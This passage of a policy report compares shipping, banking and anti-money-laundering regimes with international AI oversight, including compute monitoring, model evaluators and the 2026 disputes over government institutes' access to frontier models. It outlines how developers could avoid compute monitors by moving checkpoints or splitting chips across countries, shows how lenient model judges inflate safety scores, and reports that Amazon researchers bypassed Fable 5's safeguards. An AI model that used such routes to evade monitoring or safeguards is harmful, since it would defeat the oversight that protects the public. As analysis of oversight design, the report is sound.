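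The United States has no veto in the IMO, and its flag covers less than 1 per cent of the world's tonnage. Its threats relied on other countries' need for its ports, visas and markets, which is territorial power. It is unclear how many votes the threats changed, since oil producers had their own reasons to object and a charge on emissions is closer to a tax than to a technical standard. The IMO has imposed expensive technical rules before, such as the 2020 cut in the sulphur allowed in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent, but the United States supported that rule. The OPCW's members defied Russia and China over Syria, also with American support. Neither case suggests that a functional body could easily impose on AI developers a rule that the United States opposed.

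### Data centres and lenient hosts

Some ship registers attract owners with light oversight, and a country could attract data centres by offering the same along with cheap electricity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that cloud companies and AI developers might move their business, or just their computing work, to places with lower standards. It also calls for research on how far they would go to avoid oversight, so the size of the risk is still unknown.

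Moving a data centre is much harder than changing a ship's flag, which takes some paperwork and repainting. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, and they also need a building and a power supply. But a developer can move a training run without moving the chips. A checkpoint of a model with 400 billion parameters, including the data needed to resume training, takes up about 5.6 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 75 minutes, and 60 terabytes of training text in another 13 hours. If the developer had already rented chips in another country, it could move the run there in less than a day.

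The developer would find it harder to escape its home state, which also has a legal claim on data centres that its companies run abroad. The developer could avoid the claim on data centres by moving the work to a foreign cloud company.

Shipping suggests that other countries should put conditions on access to their markets instead of trying to make every host strict. They could refuse any model whose developer cannot prove where it was trained and who inspected the data centre, and apply the same rule to developers from countries outside the agreement. Some hosts might then compete to have a good record, as Liberia does. These conditions would have little effect on models that developers use only internally or whose weights anyone can download, which are the equivalent of tankers that never enter port. An AI treaty should also not copy MARPOL's tonnage rule, because votes in proportion to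 computing capacity would reward lenient hosts with more influence.

### Evaluators whom the developer pays

A private model evaluator is in a similar position to a classification society if the developer chooses it, pays it and can hire a different one next time. Some of shipping's remedies would transfer easily. An evaluator could refuse to take on a model until it had seen the previous evaluator's unresolved findings, and a public authority could fine evaluators for careless work. An insurer might be a better client than the developer if it had to pay for accidents caused by problems the evaluator missed.

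The scoring is the hardest part to copy. DNV's record rests on 18,350 inspections in three years, but there are only a few dozen frontier models to test. Suppose an evaluator misses one in ten of the models that have a dangerous ability. If a government retested 20 models that have one, it would still find no mistakes by the evaluator about one time in eight.

Models are easier to retest than ships, because a second tester can examine an identical copy of a model, while a ship's hull keeps rusting after the surveyor leaves. Proficiency tests like those for the OPCW's laboratories could also give evaluators a track record before anyone had to rely on them. But to retest models, a government would need its own testers, at least as good as the private ones.

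## Banking and money laundering: common rules without a treaty

Unlike ICAO and the IMO, the two main rule-makers for international banking have no treaty ratified by governments. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks need to absorb losses, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes rules against money laundering. Neither body can compel a bank to let it in, and both leave enforcement to states, yet most of the world's large banks follow their rules.

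### Home and host supervisors

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. It was half past four in the afternoon in Germany but only half past ten in the morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars they were due in return. The failure exposed a lack of coordination among national supervisors, according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*.

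The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. One of its first aims was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. In 1975 it issued a paper called the Concordat, which divided responsibility for banks' foreign offices between home and host states. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's summary of the 1983 revision, the host authority supervises the offices on its territory and the home authority supervises the group as a whole.

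The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) escaped full supervision under this division. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972, and it spread to about 70 countries. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Luxembourg's supervisor had no authority over the holding company, and nearly all the business took place outside the country. Each host authority could examine its local branches, but nobody examined the whole group, so managers could hide losses by moving them from one part to another.

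Several supervisors of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) began meeting in 1988 to share what they knew. In June 1991 its auditors reported massive fraud to the Bank of England, and on 5 July authorities in several countries closed BCCI.

A year later the Basel Committee turned parts of the Concordat into minimum standards:

- A capable home authority must supervise every international bank on the basis of accounts for the whole group, which is called consolidated supervision.
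- A bank needs the consent of both its home and host authorities to open an office abroad.
- The home authority must be able to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
- If a host authority finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The last standard matters most because the committee has no legal power of enforcement. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* explains that the committee could only encourage members to use whatever authority they had. The US Congress had already passed a law in December 1991 that made consolidated supervision at home a test for foreign banks seeking to open American offices. A bank from a poorly supervised country therefore risked losing access to New York.

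Compute monitors could face the same problem as BCCI's supervisors. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 chips of the kind described earlier in each of five countries. Each host state would see only enough computing power for about 2.5 × 10^25 operations a year, well below California's threshold. Together the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 a year, which is above it. A home authority with the whole group's records would see the total. Host states could refuse data-centre space to developers that no such authority supervised.

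### Capital rules and their reviewers

The committee's best-known rule, from 1988, sets a minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. A business loan counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value and a rich government's bond at zero. A bank with $100 billion of each therefore had risk-weighted assets of $150 billion and needed $12 billion of capital. Almost every country with internationally active banks adopted the rule, including many that had no seat on the committee.

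Later versions let large banks calculate some of the weights with their own statistical models, subject to a supervisor's approval. Banks with similar loans then reported very different risks. In a test whose results the committee published in 2013, 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans, and their answers differed enough to move a capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points. The last part of the Basel III rules, which the committee completed in 2017, therefore prevents a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure. If the standard figure is $150 billion and the bank's models give $90 billion, the bank has to use $108.75 billion.

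An AI evaluation body could copy the 2013 exercise by giving several testers the same model, which would show how much a result depends on the tester. A floor would be harder to copy because model evaluation has no agreed standard figure.

Since 2012, supervisors from other member countries have reviewed how each member turns the Basel rules into national law. By 2016 they had covered every member's rules on risk-based capital, and many governments improved their rules during the review. In December 2014 the reviewers rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was that the EU exempted certain risks in derivatives contracts, and it has kept that exemption. The committee was willing to give one of its most powerful members a bad grade, but the grade carried no penalty.

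The United States has not adopted the 2017 rules. American regulators' first proposal, in July 2023, would have raised the highest-quality capital required of the affected banks by an estimated 16 per cent. A 2024 revision reduced the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks. On 19 March 2026 the regulators issued a second full proposal (Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). Together with related changes, it would instead reduce the largest banks' requirement by up to 4.8 per cent (Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, 2026). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). The committee could not make the United States move faster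 or stop it from using the new rules to lower its banks' requirements.

### How a country gets onto the grey list

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989. Its 40 recommendations tell governments, among other things, to make money laundering a crime, to have banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and to find out who really owns companies. Members check each other's compliance through "mutual evaluations", which Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe in detail:

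1. At least four months before the visit, FATF's secretariat confirms a team of about five legal, financial and police experts, whom member governments have volunteered. The country sends the team its laws and other evidence.
2. The team spends about ten working days in the country.
3. The team and the government work on a draft report for at least 27 weeks, with comments from outside reviewers.
4. FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, debates the report and has the final say on its wording.

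The report grades the country's rules against each recommendation. It also grades how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes such as whether the authorities convict money launderers. A country with poor grades gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the government and asks for a high-level political commitment to carry it out (FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*). FATF then adds the country to its public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list.

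Officials from a listed country meet FATF's regional reviewers three times a year to report progress, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). Once the country completes its plan, a team visits to confirm the reforms before the plenary removes it from the list. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the list this way in October 2026.

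A separate black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to have banks apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar. It does not ask for stricter checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, and American banks' duties come from American law, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out. But the EU and Britain use both lists in their own rules, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025).

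### What listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, tried to separate the effect of listing from everything else that moves money across borders. They had quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 and 2,842 candidate control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

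They found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of listing.

The estimate is fragile because only 28 of the 81 countries in the main regression had been on the list, and listings made up about 0.7 per cent of the observations. It also depends on which quarters count as the time of listing, falling from 7.6 per cent with three quarters on either side of the announcement to 4.8 per cent with one. In a simpler analysis by the same researchers, inflows recovered after the initial fall, so it would be wrong to treat the 7.6 per cent loss as permanent. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect.

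Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect in data on 45 listed countries, with some series running to 2024. They estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same $100 billion economy. They put the total cost at about 1 per cent of annual GDP. They also compared each country's flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list.

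The smaller figure seems more trustworthy because it is based on more listings and several methods gave similar results. But it covers only formal channels, and some of the money may have moved through informal ones. It also measures the pressure on governments, not whether money laundering fell.

The sudden drop is surprising because markets usually know that a listing is coming. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute it to many banks updating their compliance software only when the official list appears. The software then sends more payments to staff for manual checks, and some banks end the relationship. FATF's judgement thus affects banks even where no law requires them to act on it. An AI body might have a similar effect if cloud companies, insurers and large customers used its findings, though no such list currently exists.

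### Poor countries, paper reforms and powerful members

Critics say the system hurts poor countries most. The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). Some were wealthy, such as Monaco and Kuwait, but seven were on the UN's list of least developed countries, which make up less than a quarter of UN members. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that capital inflows fell about twice as much after listing in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones. Research they cite also links listing to lower development aid.

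Another criticism is that governments pass laws to satisfy evaluators and then do little to enforce them. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in least developed countries had received a low grade for effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). This might mean that the new laws go unenforced, or that the standards depend on police forces and courts these countries cannot afford.

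FATF has responded to both complaints. It changed its listing criteria to ease the burden on the least developed countries and focus on countries that pose greater risks to the financial system (FATF, 2024). In October 2026 it agreed to adapt its assessments to countries with little capacity, so they can start with the reforms that matter most (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). The evaluation round that began in late 2025 also gives more weight to results, but it is too early to tell whether this will reduce the number of reforms that exist only on paper.

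FATF has been less successful with powerful states. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for finding out who owns companies, but FATF did not put the country on the grey list. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and is due to publish it in December. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not put Russia on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

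### The ICT4Peace proposal

The ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva wants AI governance to follow the example of finance after the 2008 crisis. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that governments then agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking to each state. He proposes three layers for AI:

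| Layer | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Binding international core | Loss of human control, and biological, cyber or military misuse, for the most advanced systems only |
| Voluntary cooperation | Common testing methods, incident reports and documentation, and mutual recognition of assessments |
| National discretion | Everything else, including content, data and industrial policy |

A system would fall under the core if its training took at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and it had shown abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold. In return for accepting the core, poorer countries would get help with adapting open models and sharing computing power. Stauffacher considers this bargain essential because most countries have no frontier developers and would otherwise gain little. He does not say who would inspect data centres, test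 models or punish violations.

The narrow core is politically attractive because a government can accept it without giving up the rest of its AI policy. But the banking precedent is less narrow than Stauffacher suggests. Basel members agree to apply the committee's standards to all their internationally active banks, and systemically important banks face extra requirements. The standards also aren't binding in the sense he wants, as the American delay shows.

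His threshold also works differently from the one for banks. The Basel Committee measures large banks in five categories, such as size and complexity, and calculates each bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's biggest banks. A bank whose five shares average 1.3 per cent or more is classed as systemically important. This suits banks because a bank becomes less of a danger to the system as its share shrinks, whereas an AI model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when its competitors grow.

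A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. If better training methods halved the operations needed for a given ability each year, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would take only 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. The panel would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep covering that ability, so the core would take in more and more developers and stop being narrow.

The high threshold suits compute monitoring because a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days would take about 320,000 of the chips described earlier and 480 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Model evaluation is harder to fit in, because testers have to examine a model before anyone knows whether its abilities bring it under the core. Their work would therefore have to begin outside the core.

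### Would exclusion hurt an AI developer?

Basel and FATF rules are effective because banks depend on each other. A bank that trades internationally needs dollars, and most large dollar payments pass through banks in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to handling payments for countries under American sanctions. It paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear some dollar payments through New York for a year. Banks with a large home market also depend on banks abroad. China, for example, joined the Basel Committee in 2009 and applied the committee's rules to banks that do most of their business at home but also want to operate abroad.

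An AI developer with a large home market depends on foreigners mainly for customers. It can train a model and sell it at home even if every other country refuses the model. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year, 10 per cent of it in a country that threatens to shut it out. It would rather pay $100 million for testing than lose $4 billion of sales. But if the country demanded a three-month delay to each new model, and the delay drove away 15 per cent of the developer's customers worldwide, complying would cost $6 billion and the developer would do better to leave that country. If countries that together provided 30 per cent of its revenue made the same demand, refusing would cost it $12 billion, so it would have a reason to accept the delay.

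Exclusion by a single market is therefore more likely to get a model tested than to delay its release. Developers must already follow the EU's rules for AI models to have access to its market. A country with few customers would need to act with others, as countries that use FATF's lists do. Exclusion would also have much less effect on a developer that depended on government contracts at home.

In AI, the closest equivalent to dollar payments is the supply of advanced chips, which a developer needs even if it sells nothing abroad. The United States can pressure most foreign developers through export controls, but other governments have no comparable leverage over American developers, except perhaps Taiwan, whose companies make the chips, and the Netherlands, whose companies make the most advanced chipmaking machines.

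## Government AI testing institutes and the 2026 disputes over access to models

Most government institutes that test AI models have to ask the developer for access, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to hand over its records. The closest thing to an international body organised by function for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members. They have agreed on some testing methods, but their access to the newest models depends mainly on American companies and, as two disputes in 2026 showed, on the American government.

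### A network of ten members

Britain set up its institute in November 2023, the month it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States soon founded its own. According to the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, the two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. A wider network followed that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

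The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its new name omits the word "safety", as do the current names of the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network has narrowed its work to the science of measurement, whereas Haas expected functional bodies to take on more tasks over time.

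The network's members don't entirely agree on its purpose. The British describe it as a shared effort to build internationally recognised ways of measuring AI. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says the United States participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China attended the Bletchley Park summit but does not belong to the network, and it would find it hard to join on those terms.

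The network has no legal powers and can use only the access to models that its members and the developers provide. It works rather like the Basel Committee, where officials who do the same job in different countries meet to compare methods. But bank supervisors already had legal power over their own banks when they first met in Basel. The EU has some similar power over models sold in Europe, while the British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements.

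### What the joint exercises found

Members have run three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried their methods on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

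The largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It had two parts, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People in the participating countries then checked those judgements in their own languages.

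The agents passed about 40 per cent of the English tests, slightly more than in the other languages overall, although they did worse in English on some kinds of task. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise, where models only held a conversation, the best results were about 99 per cent. The comparison is loose because the models and topics differed, but it suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do harm when it has tools.

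The two model judges disagreed with the human markers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose people would pass 400 of 1,000 test runs, and a model judge disagrees with them on 230. If all 230 errors were lenient, the judge would pass 630 runs, and an agent that behaved safely 40 per cent of the time would score 63 per cent. The real distortion would be smaller, because some errors are too strict.

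Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They began with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens an attempt. Each institute then changed something different:

- One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed.
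- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though a more capable model might have used the extra tokens better.
- Changing a single tool or instruction made no significant difference.
- The models ran into faults in the test computers on between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks they failed.

The faults can make a model look much less capable than it is. If a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks and encounters faults on 20 of the other 50, it could have scored anywhere from 50 to 70 without them.

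Testers' results can also differ by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task and two institutes each let it try ten times, their success rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time, even if their methods are identical. Over all 40 tasks in Cybench, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points. A body settling a dispute between two testers would need agreed figures for how large a gap chance can produce before it could conclude that either had made a mistake.

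The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) makes clear that the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The institutes published the July results without naming the models, so no developer lost business and no government had to defend a national champion. The exercises are therefore good science but weak evidence that the network could deliver an unwelcome judgement. The United States is also not listed as a participant in the last two exercises.

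### Agreed methods and open questions

In February 2026 the network published the points its members had agreed on. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and read transcripts to check that nothing went wrong.

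The network completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a practical guide for outside testers. It advises them to define precisely which ability they want to measure, then look for questions that are hard enough to separate strong models and unlikely to have leaked into the training data. They should adjust their instructions until the model performs at the level the test is meant to measure, and record every change. When software marks the answers, people should mark a sample too, which seems sensible given how badly the model judges did in the July 2025 exercise.

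The document covers only automated tests that others have already designed. It leaves out attempts to get around a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, experiments on whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and the interpretation of results. A government worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks would need most of these, so the members have so far agreed on the easier part of the job. They plan to work on agents next.

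Members and companies had also listed five questions they could not settle:

- Should a test start from a theory of how an ability would lead to harm in the real world?
- What should testers do first when they lack time and money?
- Which methods and results should they share, and which should they keep secret?
- How closely should reports follow a common template?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of just the model?

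The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that three members have since published. France's institute would begin with the decision a test is meant to inform, and use quick tests to see where closer study is worthwhile. Singapore's recommends realistic test environments and attention to how a system reaches its result. Canada's favours publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous data and details of how to defeat model protections.

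The Canadian answer is reasonable, but it is a problem for an international body because other governments can check less of the evidence when the ability is more dangerous, so they have to trust whoever ran the test. The OPCW can send samples to more than one of its approved laboratories, but doing the same for AI would require giving several institutes access to the same unreleased model.

### How the British and American institutes get access

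The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it that power would require legislation. Developers voluntarily give it access to models before release, and they benefit from the testing, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

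Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how this works when relations are good. A British minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute, the American government and several private firms together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's protections.

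The arrangement is also rather secretive. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a running commentary on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public has no list of developers that have refused the institute access, though it can look up which countries have refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

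CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also works by agreement with developers. It has had arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI is in a stronger position than the British institute, however, because the Commerce Department also runs export controls. A developer that refuses a CAISI request has to consider what other officials in the department might do.

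On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order provides for a voluntary preview, with a classified threshold, in which the American government sees the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". The government had therefore claimed first access before either dispute began.

### June: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

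Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong protections and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's protections. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about this. On the afternoon of 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to both models.

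The order applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic needed a licence to give them access. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company cut off everybody, including Americans (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Accounts differ on whom the order covered. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a ban on non-US nationals, whereas Rasser writes of models that "went dark worldwide".

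| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | American organisations approved by the government |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. As written, the order also applied to the British government's testers, who had examined both models before launch and would have needed an American licence to continue testing them.

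The technical case for the order looks weak, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new protections and found them extremely strong. Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the original claim before the government acted.

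The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export law, but when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with proper emergency powers, and wants allies eventually to accept each other's reviews, as aviation authorities do with certificates.

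Other countries' institutes had little influence. When the network met in Seoul in July, delegates asked for access to relevant American government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave everyone else at a disadvantage.

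The American government, by contrast, came out of the episode with better access. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. In late June officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request before a launch. By August the government was reportedly approving both companies' lists of partners for their most advanced models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

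### September: the British institute loses early access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

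On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official justified the request by saying that "they’re American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request was for a delay, though some outlets called it a ban, and no law obliged the companies to comply.

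It is less clear whether the request also explains why the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does. But Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, and the model was released more than three weeks before the request became public.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, and Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, announced the reversal the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke.

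During that time the institute lost the chance to influence some launches by finding problems that could be fixed before release. The request covered models the two companies had released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. After a launch, the institute still needs the developer's help to test a version with reduced protections.

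The public lost a second check for serious flaws. If American and British testers each miss one serious flaw in five, and their mistakes are independent, only one in 25 gets past both. Removing the British test would then make a flaw five times as likely to go undetected. The benefit of a second test is probably smaller than this, because the two countries' testers use similar methods and may overlook the same things. EASA's re-examination of the Boeing 737 MAX was useful largely because its engineers did not simply repeat the FAA's work.

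As a fallback, the institute can download open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and test them on its own computers without anyone's permission. The AI Security Institute has found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that relied on open models alone would therefore learn about a new level of ability months after the leading companies had reached it, when anyone else could also download a model that had it.

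### American permission and British expertise

When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the October arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models (NDTV Profit). The arrangement also does not give Britain a right to test models. As Rozen reports it, American developers can now share them early without getting into trouble with the Trump administration, but they can still decide not to.

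This supports the view that model evaluation depends on the developer's home state. Testers in London can work without travelling to America, but the White House interrupted the tests by asking two companies to stop, then allowed them to resume by reversing its position. Its authority over the developers was enough to do this without passing a law or claiming any power over British territory.

A more favourable reading is that the institute regained access through its expertise. Britain had no legal hold on either company and no chips to withhold, yet it waited only a few weeks for access. It has the best-funded government institute of this kind, and evaluators in the United States use the institute's testing software. On 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both broken into its hardest simulated company network. The models ran without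 the protections that normally stop them from helping with attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). So the institute evidently had deep access to OpenAI's models again and was producing results that the American government would want to know about.

Britain's expertise in testing probably made its access worth restoring, but the public accounts of the reversal don't mention test results. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited conversations at a summit with King Charles III. Britain is also one of America's closest allies. There would be stronger evidence that expertise matters if a country with good testers and cooler relations with Washington had also regained access, but the October announcement concerned only Britain.

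The institute's expertise also becomes outdated quickly without access to new models. Its staff took five months to build the simulated network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours. To design a harder test, they need to see what the latest models can do. If the United States withheld models for a year, the British institute would gradually lose the expertise that gives it bargaining power.

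### Evaluators inside the developers' offices

Private testers can also examine models early. They helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave similar American organisations, but not the British institute, access to Mythos 5.1. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

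Embedding evaluators in AI companies could let institutes examine models that are used only internally, which they do not see when they borrow a finished model for a few weeks before release. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, test intermediate versions and ask engineers about odd results. American bank examiners already work full time inside the largest banks for similar reasons.

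Those examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas a private evaluator would depend on a contract with the developer, much as a classification society depends on one with a shipowner. The contract could make the evaluator more independent by guaranteeing a fixed term and the right to publish findings without the developer's approval.

A private contract would not remove the home state's power either. The June order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so it would have shut out any foreign member of an embedded team. A team of only Americans could have continued working, but other governments might have trusted American evaluators reporting on American companies as little as Moscow trusted Euratom.

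## The European Union's AI Office: testing as a condition of market access

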